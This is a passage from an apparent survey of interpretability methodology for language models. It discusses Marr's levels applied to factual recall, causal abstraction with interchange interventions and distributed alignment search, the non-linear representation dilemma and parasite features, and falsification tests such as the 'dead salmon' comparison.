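A computational account should also say why the system has this capacity. Vilas and colleagues point to the setting, since people who use a chatbot expect true answers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start instead from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next token. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. If recalling facts works the same way, a model should do better on capitals that people often write about. The formal definition treats all facts in the domain alike, so it would not predict this difference.

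At the algorithmic level, Vilas and colleagues propose a procedure called attribute extraction:

1. *H*ₛ = AttributeBoost(*S*)
2. *H*ₛᵣ = AttributeBoost(*S*, *R*)
3. *H*ᵣ = AttributeBoost(*R*)
4. *H* = AttributeCombine(*H*ₛ, *H*ₛᵣ, *H*ᵣ)
5. *A* = AttributeMax(*H*)

Each *H* is a list of scores, one for every word in a vocabulary. Suppose "France" adds two points each to "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds two points each to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has the highest score, four points, although neither step alone put it ahead of every other word.

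They based this procedure on *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), a study mainly of the model Pythia-2.8b. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that read from the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it. Other heads read from the relation and raise many possible answers of the right type. For "Germany has capital city", these heads favour cities such as London and Rome as well as Berlin. A third group does both, and MLP layers further boost answers of the right type. Subject heads can raise irrelevant answers, as when one promotes "basketball" for a prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from.

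The next level down has to say what kind of operation AttributeBoost is. Vilas and colleagues suggest a **key-value memory**, which consists of many pairs of vectors. The key in each pair detects a pattern in the input, and the value supplies associated information. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had pointed out that a transformer's MLP layers (also called feed-forward layers) have this form. Leaving out constant terms,

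MLP(**x**) = Σᵢ *f*(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

where **x** is the list of numbers for one token, **k**ᵢ contains the weights into neuron *i*, **v**ᵢ contains the weights out of it, and *f* is a simple non-linear function. The better **x** matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds. One key might respond to "France", with a value that raises "Paris", "euro" and "French".

To find out what such memories contain, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model. For each key, an expert read the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and found at least one recognisable pattern, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in "substitutes". The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random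 guess. In the lower layers, the two almost never matched. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may encode words differently, in which case their method could not have read those values.

The implementation level names the components that carry out the operation. Vilas and colleagues suggest MLP layers or attention layers, since either can work as a key-value memory. They predict that, in the MLP case, some keys should respond strongly to the subject and the matching values should promote the subject's attributes. The result should also differ from that of an untrained model.

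### How one level constrains another

Vilas and colleagues recommend working on several levels at once because a finding at one level can rule out proposals at the others. They call these effects **mutual constraints**. For example, a transformer's architecture limits which algorithms it could use. Pythia reads from left to right, so when it processes "Germany" in "Germany has capital city", it has no information yet about which fact will be needed. Whatever it looks up at that point must cover many facts about Germany, and a later step must select among them.

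The algorithm also affects which wrong answers a model ranks highly. If the model adds separate contributions from the subject and the relation, its runner-up answers should include both other facts about the subject and other answers of the right type. Chughtai and colleagues found many wrong answers of both kinds near the top of Pythia's predictions. A single lookup that retrieved only the correct attribute would not explain them.

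Lower-level evidence from a newer experiment challenges the account. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers work on Merkel's name and gave the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but would fail if any layer were removed. Over 2,000 facts per model, these sets averaged about five of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, they found a second set that also worked, usually larger and deeper in the network.

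Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common picture of facts stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their finding that AttributeBoost involves more than one step may matter more for the four-level account. In 44.5% of the LLaMA cases, the model needed the intermediate representations of the name from earlier layers as well as the finished one. The algorithm would have to be revised to include them.

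The experiment provides less evidence about MLPs themselves, because Hochman and colleagues replaced the input to whole layers, each of which contains both attention heads and an MLP, and so could not separate the contributions of the two. They also admit that the model may not use the second set of layers in normal operation. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), from a month later, still describes the evidence that models store facts in MLPs as strong, and cites attempts to decode facts from MLPs and to edit them there. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves mathematically that a wide enough MLP layer can store a set of facts and recall every one correctly. In Craver's terms, the proof gives a how-possibly account.

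Where recall happens also varies from model to model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall suffered most when the early MLP layers were blocked in most GPT-style models, but when the early attention layers were blocked in most Qwen models. Some sizes of LLaMA matched the GPT-style pattern and others the Qwen pattern. An implementation-level claim that locates recall in the MLPs therefore can't cover transformers in general, though an algorithm-level claim might.

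### Conclusions that a result does not yet support

Hu and colleagues cite Vilas and colleagues' work as a high-level framework but argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. They offer five principles and a starting principle that applies to all five. Each one concerns a gap between what a researcher has observed and what they want to conclude.

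The starting principle is that every inference depends on measurement. A pattern found with one method may be partly a product of that method. For example, activation patching results can change with how the researcher alters the input and which score measures the effect. So before drawing conclusions about the mechanism, a researcher should ask how much of the result would hold if those choices were different.

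The first principle concerns the **object of explanation**. A successful search for interpretable neurons does not show that neurons are the right units for explaining the behaviour, because the search looked only at neurons. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and compare it with neighbouring hypotheses. Someone who finds a neuron for France could check whether the model's other neurons still carry the same information without it.

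The second principle separates information that is present from information that is used, and the third separates causal relevance from causal role. In factual recall, a probe might decode "Paris" from the activations at "France" even if no later layer uses it from that position. Ablation might show that an attention head matters without showing whether it supplies the answer, identifies the type of answer required, or keeps other components working.

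Knowing each component's role does not show how the roles fit together, which Hu and colleagues call **organisation**. Two parts might work independently, back each other up, or depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on the two halves of a mouse's brain. Chughtai and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia. They patched the heads that read from the relation, and performance did not fall on average. This suggests that those heads do not rely on information about the subject, so the two contributions to the answer are at least partly separate.

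The fifth principle is to look for **invariants**, or what stays the same when the network or the conditions change. A mechanism found in one network may not exist in another. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. If so, it was better to explain the algorithm than the components, and the researcher returns to the first principle with a new hypothesis.

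The table below shows roughly what the two groups' criteria imply would pass or fail for factual recall, though neither group sets them out this way. The first four rows come from Vilas and colleagues and the rest from Hu and colleagues.

| Step | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The definition predicts when the model answers correctly, including when the relation changes | The model says "Paris" whatever the question about France |
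| Algorithm | The steps predict both right and wrong answers better than rival algorithms do | A rival algorithm predicts the same answers |
| Primitive operation | The operation appears in trained models across several tasks | Untrained models show the same pattern |
| Implementation | Named components perform the operation, and changing them has the predicted effect | The components matter, but nobody can say what they compute |
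| Measurement | The result survives reasonable changes of method | The result depends on one choice of score or input |
| Object of explanation | The chosen units explain the behaviour better than finer or coarser ones | Researchers examined only one kind of unit |
| Use | Changing the information alters later computation as predicted | A probe reads the information, but nothing depends on it |
| Role | An intervention separates rival accounts of what a part does | Several accounts predict the same effect |
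| Organisation | Combined interventions show how the parts depend on one another | The parts have known roles but unknown connections |
| Invariants | The mechanism holds across the networks and conditions the claim covers | It holds only for the network or prompts first studied |

### Pass marks or questions?

Most of these conditions are qualitative. Vilas and colleagues ask for falsifiable predictions, comparisons with untrained models and rival mechanisms, and tests that would probably expose a wrong proposal, but they don't say how well a proposal must do. Geva and colleagues' 3.5% match rate in the upper layers is almost 9,000 times better than chance, so the values clearly contain some information about the next word. Yet for more than 96% of the memories in those layers, the value's top-ranked word was not the one that followed. Two researchers could accept the framework and still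 disagree about whether this result supports key-value memory as a primitive.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't set a pass mark. They say that the principles are not a "static checklist" and that one study may address only some of them, in any order. This is sensible advice for planning research, but it means that a study can fail by their standard only if it claims more than it has shown.

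No study seems to have followed either proposal in full, though Hu and colleagues' principles date only from 2026. The four-level account of factual recall combines separate studies of different models, and Vilas and colleagues present it as an illustration. They say that the field still needs studies that sketch a mechanism at all four levels, but they consider an account with gaps worth testing as long as researchers intend to fill them in.

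Most later work uses Marr's levels to classify research rather than to evaluate it. Ku and colleagues arrange methods from cognitive science under his three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for methods of explaining AI, and adds that these methods have yielded only partial explanations of relatively simple processes. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) comes closer to using the levels for evaluation. It warns that a model may match people at the computational level while using a different algorithm, and recommends ablations and other interventions to check whether it does.

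*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying the framework. It examines networks that earlier researchers thought used different algorithms for modular addition, the kind of sum in which 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Both kinds of network place the two numbers on a circle, but "clock" networks add their angles while "pizza" networks average their positions. McCracken and colleagues argue that these are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network combines several such groups until one answer stands out. They supported this with proofs and with tests in which they replaced the neurons' activity with simple wave functions, and the networks remained accurate across many training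 settings.

That study covers the task, an algorithm, its building blocks and their implementation, and it checks for invariants across architectures. But McCracken and colleagues mention the framework of Vilas and colleagues only as a way to look back at their own results. Addition also has an exact definition and a small, complete set of inputs, and factual recall has neither.

### Can the levels be separated in a trained network?

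Marr took his inspiration from computers, and *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that engineers design computers to conform precisely to a high-level description. A cash register has a separate algorithm because somebody chose one and built a machine to run it. Training a neural network doesn't require it to divide neatly into an algorithm and its implementation.

Vilas and colleagues reply that most of the levels are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary. Computer science formally distinguishes a problem from an algorithm that solves it, and descriptions of the implementation use engineering terms such as MLP layers and attention heads. They concede that algorithms and primitives are harder to distinguish, because both describe operations. Whether an operation counts as primitive depends on evidence that the system uses it as a building block.

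This shows that researchers can write four kinds of description, not that a network has one correct description of each kind. An example from He and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Some image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Researchers could say that classifiers and people perform the same task with different algorithms, or that the classifiers perform a different task, recognising objects by texture. He and colleagues think that different researchers may be justified in choosing either description. They also accept that the distinction between algorithm and implementation may be weaker in artificial networks because the units are so simple, and Ku and colleagues agree that neural networks blur it.

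Researchers draw the lines between levels in different places. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) assigns mechanistic interpretability to the implementation level, while Vilas and colleagues count several circuit studies as also describing algorithms. Hamrick and Mohamed had already brought the levels into machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020). According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the algorithm in one of their examples was the procedure that trains the network, not anything the trained network does. The 2024 paper argues that, without some prior interpretation, a trained network's representations and algorithm can be identified only trivially, as its activations and its whole calculation.

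The levels can still be a useful set of questions despite this. The idea that they constrain each other is harder to defend, because two descriptions can test each other only if they could have conflicted. The equation for a key-value memory is the ordinary equation of an MLP layer with the weights renamed, so it holds even for a network with random weights. The fact that MLP layers can implement key-value memories is therefore not evidence that recall works that way. Attention layers can implement them too, so finding that Qwen models rely on attention would not be evidence against the proposal either.

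The evidence has to come from what the keys and values contain in a trained model, and from whether changing them affects recall as the algorithm predicts. Vilas and colleagues point to causal abstraction for testing the effects of these changes.

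## Causal abstraction: matching an algorithm to the network under intervention

Nobody can follow the complete causal account that a network's weights and activations give of its behaviour. A short algorithm is easy to follow, but it may have nothing to do with what happens inside the network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test whether an algorithm matches a network. On their view, the algorithm explains the network if intervening on a step of the algorithm leads to the same output as the corresponding intervention on the matching part of the network.

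### Two causal models and an alignment

A **causal model** consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value, overriding its rule while leaving the other rules in place. Short programs and neural networks both fit this definition. In a neural network, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), having a particular causal structure means satisfying statements about what would happen under interventions.

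An **alignment** links the two models. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, along with a map that translates those activations into a value of the variable. Some activations may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the fullest statement of the theory. In simplified notation, the algorithm *A* is an abstraction of the network *N* if

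τ(Run(*N* under *i*)) = Run(*A* under ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* on the network that the alignment can translate. Here ω translates the intervention and τ translates the resulting state. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and must get the same answer either way. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone does not say where the network represents each variable. The separate groups of activations do that.

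### A network that adds three numbers

The 2021 paper illustrates the test with a network that takes three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. To test whether a group of activations, *L*, holds *S*, a researcher can use an **interchange intervention**, which runs a model on one input (the base) but gives one variable the value it takes on another input (the source).

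1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes *S* = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes *S* = 9 and outputs 15.
3. With the base input and *S* set to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activations at *L*, and inserts them into a run on the base.

If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 12. The source run supplies the pattern of activations that stands for 9, so nobody needs to know it beforehand. If the network still outputs 6, changing *L* made no difference, and if it outputs 15, *L* carries *z* as well. Either result refutes the hypothesis for this choice of *L*.

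An output of 12 supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Every number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The source (4, 6, 9) would tell the possibilities apart:

| What *L* contributes to the answer | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| *x* only | 9 | 9 |
| *y* only | 9 | 10 |
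| *z* only | 9 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and therefore a million pairs.

No number of matches would show that the network has already added *x* and *y* at *L*. If *L* held the two digits separately, the swap would bring both across and the output would be the same. To rule this out, a researcher has to test other algorithms too. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests several on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares algorithms whose intermediate variable is a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three, and scores each one at every layer.

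A failed test also doesn't rule out the algorithm, because the network might compute *x* + *y* somewhere else. Researchers therefore search over many alignments and reject the algorithm only if none of them works. The strength of the evidence for or against the algorithm then depends on which alignments they considered.

### Accuracy and graded faithfulness

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers usually report **interchange-intervention accuracy** (IIA), the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree:

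IIA = E*ᵢ*~*P* [ 1{ output of *N* under *i* = output of *A* under ω(*i*) } ]

*P* is the probability distribution from which the researcher draws interventions, and 1{…} equals 1 if the outputs agree (after translation) and 0 if they don't. If they agree on 870 of 1,000 interventions, the estimated IIA is 87%. When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is just the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

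Geiger, Lu and their co-authors first applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A classifier built on BERT scored 88% on the hardest test, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46%. The dataset's labels came from an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, so the researchers could test whether either network had learned a similar algorithm. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the algorithm's causal structure and the LSTM did not. The researchers present this result as a reply to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact explanations of trained networks.

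Saying that an algorithm partly matches a network requires a measure of the match, and accuracy is only one option. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues treat **faithfulness** as a matter of degree and let the researcher choose how to score a mismatch, which interventions to test, and how to combine the scores. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' 2023 draft of *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of approximating addition by rounding numbers down to multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the approximation adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. If all final digits are equally likely, this mismatch occurs in 45% of sums. The same approximation can therefore be correctly described as having an average error of 4.5, a maximum error of 10, or an accuracy of 55%.

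This flexibility makes sense when the stakes vary. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs but not for others. But it also means that the theory sets no threshold for success. A circuit that matches its algorithm on 95% of random pairs could fail on every pair that matters.

### Finding the right directions

The addition example assumed that *x* + *y* had a group of neurons to itself. Networks often spread several variables over the same neurons. The 2023 draft gives an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are each 0 or 1. The two neurons hold them in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

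*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

Swapping *y*₁ between two runs would change a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives two directions that each carry one input, and the researcher can swap the values along those directions instead.

In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced **distributed alignment search** (DAS) to find it. For a single direction **v** of length 1, the intervention changes the activations **h** to

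**h**new = **h**base + (**v** · **h**source − **v** · **h**base) **v**

The component of the base activations along **v** takes the source's value, and everything at right angles to **v** stays the same. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation, makes swaps like this along one or more directions, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's. Training then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out pairs.

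DAS can find variables that don't show up in any single neuron. It also uses the hypothesis as its training target, so if some direction makes the hypothesis look right, DAS will find it. A high score shows that such a direction exists, but the network may not use it for the purpose the algorithm describes.

### What the view has going for it

The best argument for causal abstraction is that it gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects it to the old philosophical problem of when a physical system runs a program. Early accounts held that a system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states so that the transitions match. Critics replied with "triviality arguments" that, given enough freedom in choosing the map, almost anything runs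 almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror the program's. Causal abstraction turns that requirement into an equation researchers can check.

Interchange interventions also test a requirement set by the mechanists Kaplan and Craver, that the dependencies in a model correspond to causal relations among a mechanism's components. Craver's criteria for real parts are stricter than those of causal abstraction. He wants several independent methods to detect a part, whereas in causal abstraction a direction found by DAS alone can serve as a variable.

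Geiger and colleagues also argue that the theory covers most existing methods, which makes the results of those methods easier to compare. Activation patching, for example, is usually an interchange intervention. When Yao and colleagues patched the layer-13 head of Pythia-1b with activations from plural sentences, they were in effect testing an algorithm in which the subject's number determines the verb form.

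**Causal mediation analysis** measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component. In the addition network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3) raises the output from 6 to 12, a total effect of 6. If keeping the original input but inserting the new input's activations at *L* also raises the output by 6, then *L* carries the whole effect. This amounts to testing a three-variable algorithm in which the input determines the component's value and that value determines the output.

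**Causal scrubbing**, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether a network still performs well after a researcher replaces activations in ways that should not matter if a hypothesis is true. If *L* carries only *x* + *y*, for example, then its activations for (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with those for (3, 0, 8), because both sums are 3. If this replacement changed the output for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 11, it would mean that *z* was also reaching the output through *L*. The researcher makes replacements like this throughout the network, and uses activations from random inputs wherever a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

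Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues therefore have to represent the method with a much simpler causal model, whose one intermediate variable indicates whether scrubbing has occurred. They represent ablation in the same way, and concede that ablation studies "do not characterize how that concept is used". The common language of causal abstraction can thus express very weak claims as well as strong ones. An ablation result is formally a causal abstraction, but the "algorithm" it supports gives almost no information about how the network works.

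### Any algorithm, any network

DAS looks only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment may use any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

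- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, there is some setting of the activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

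Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory, but large language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

The theorem holds roughly because the activations identify the input that produced them. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. In the addition example, one map would show that the network adds *x* and *y* first, and another that it adds *y* and *z* first, both with perfect accuracy.

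Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm with the right outputs, so the theorem does not imply that a network that adds can be matched to an algorithm that multiplies. Interventions were meant to distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers, and the theorem shows that they cannot do this when the maps are unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as non-linear maps to test whether researchers could find the maps that the theorem shows exist. In their first task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to determine whether the first two groups matched each other if and only if the last two did. With rotations, the accuracy for an algorithm that computes both comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it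 exceeded 80% even when the small network had random weights.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained, randomly initialised models of every size.

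These results go further than the theorem, because the random models violate its last assumption. A model that can't do the task can't be doing it by the proposed algorithm, so the map must be supplying the missing computation. But in the first task, every type of map failed on an algorithm that copied the first group of numbers to an intermediate variable, scoring around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for it. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models also aligned less well than the random ones.

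Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the **non-linear representation dilemma**. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but with more powerful maps, a good score may reflect the map rather than the network. There is no agreed way to decide how powerful the maps should be.

### Ways to limit the map

The simplest reply is to keep the maps linear, and the results for the 410-million-parameter model give some support for this. The model began to learn the names task around training step 3,000, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with its performance. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, so its accuracy did not indicate what the model could do.

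Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot make it formal. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, worry that allowing only linear maps is too restrictive, since simple recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) can store sequences in a layered, "onion"-like code that linear maps miss. They would prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

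Another reply is to demand that an alignment work on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which maps to admit is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. In the names task, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and its accuracy was low. This is what one would expect if the map had succeeded by memorising, since a real check for ABAB order should not depend on which names are in the sentence.

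The new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs, though, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps also worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. Researchers therefore have to choose test inputs that differ in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm.

A third option is to assume in advance how networks encode information and allow only maps that fit that assumption. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where researchers have reason to think the variable has a linear code. But researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how networks encode information, and they can't do that if they have to assume the answer first. Research on probes ran into the same problem. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and researchers proposed several ways of penalising complexity but didn't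 agree on one.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features*, a follow-up from November 2026, weakens the case for relying on linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a language model that handles English agreement correctly, then add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A researcher then tests an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

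The algorithm can pass. Suppose that a second direction controls the verb, which is plural when the value is above 0, and that "the man" and "the woman" both sit at −0.5, since both are singular. Their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (+1, −0.5). Let **v** point halfway between the two directions, at 45 degrees to each. Using the formula for DAS, swapping the woman's value along **v** into the man's run gives

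(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second number is now above 0, so the model produces a plural verb. The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues call this a **parasite feature**, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

They prove that linear maps can produce parasite features whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions. They then find a parasite feature for the gender algorithm in Pythia-1b. The map they use is only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

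Their second case is more worrying because it uses an algorithm that researchers might seriously propose, unlike the gender algorithm. An existing benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models add two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. For 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a one is carried. If a model uses this variable, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

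Further tests suggest that the map had not found a genuine carry variable. The model normally gets 99.1% of these sums right. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, it still got 98.8% right, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of a model can sometimes make up for an ablation. Sutter and colleagues could also use the same distinction between carrying and not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which we would not expect with a genuine carry variable.

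The geometry also differed from that of a genuine variable. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. When they fitted the same kind of map to ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and inputs already lay in the region for their own verb form.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. They define a parasite as requiring two causally independent directions without defining independence formally, so applying the definition takes judgement. Knowledge of English is enough to judge independence for gender and verb number, whereas the carry required an ablation and a closer look at the geometry. Comparing a trained network with a random one would help to expose a map that performs the whole computation itself,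 but it might miss a parasite, which can use a direction that the trained network uses for something else.

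## Statistical testing and falsification

Some researchers hold that an explanation of a network counts only if it has passed a test it could have failed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability researchers had too often mistaken intuition for evidence. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not it reflects what the network does. Intuitions about small systems can also fail for large ones. For example, most values drawn from a bell curve lie near its centre, but when points are drawn from the equivalent distribution in hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the centre.

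One of their two case studies is the saliency map, which highlights influential parts of an image. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all the weights in image classifiers with random ones and found that many saliency methods still drew nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked right even when they contained little information about the classifier.

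The other case study concerns single neurons. One team found a neuron in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text's tone was positive or negative. Others later removed this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

### Severe tests

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a **severe test**, one that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Many saliency maps would have looked just as sensible if the classifier's weights were random, so their appearance agrees with the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the highlighted regions but does not test it severely.

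A claim can also be probable without being well tested, a distinction Mayo drew in *Severe Testing* (2019). Pythia-1b usually makes its verbs agree with their subjects, so some part of it almost certainly carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. This accuracy does not support any particular account of which part does.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a hypothesis testable by rewriting it in steps, from "very weak" to "strong". Their example concerns neurons in general, but the same steps work for a claim about one neuron in Pythia-1b:

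| Strength | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | This neuron detects plurals | Nothing definite, because "detects" is too vague |
| Weak | The neuron is more active after plural subjects than after singular ones | No difference in activation |
| Average | Ablating the neuron makes the model worse at agreement | No loss of accuracy |
| Strong | Ablating the neuron does the most damage on the plural subjects to which it responds most strongly, and more damage than ablating any direction spread across many neurons | Equal damage on singular subjects, or greater damage from ablating such a direction |

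The weak version is falsifiable, but checking it is not a severe test. With so many neurons in Pythia-1b, some would be more active after plural subjects by chance. The strong version includes a rival account, in which the model represents grammatical number across many neurons, and describes a result that would favour the rival. A researcher would still have to decide how large a difference to require.

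### The dead salmon

In a famous example from neuroscience, a method detected an effect where none existed. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. An analysis of a kind common at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared related to the task.

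Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels, and researchers often test each voxel separately. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels will seem to respond even if none does. Researchers can correct for this by making each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Craig Bennett explained in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the aim of the salmon study was to persuade the minority of researchers who still skipped such corrections to use them.

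Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same kind of problem. They define a "dead salmon" as a case where researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. To produce one, they gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activity related to whether each review was positive or negative. They found nominally significant correlations in several layers. A probe trained on the activations also did better than chance.

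The comparison with the salmon is only partly apt. As Méloux and colleagues point out, correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the salmon's scattered correlations. The success of probes on random networks is harder to remove because it need not be a statistical accident. Unlike a dead fish shown photographs, a random network transforms its input and preserves much of the information in it, so a probe can find real information in the activations that is unrelated to anything the network learned.

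### Three choices and four ways to fail

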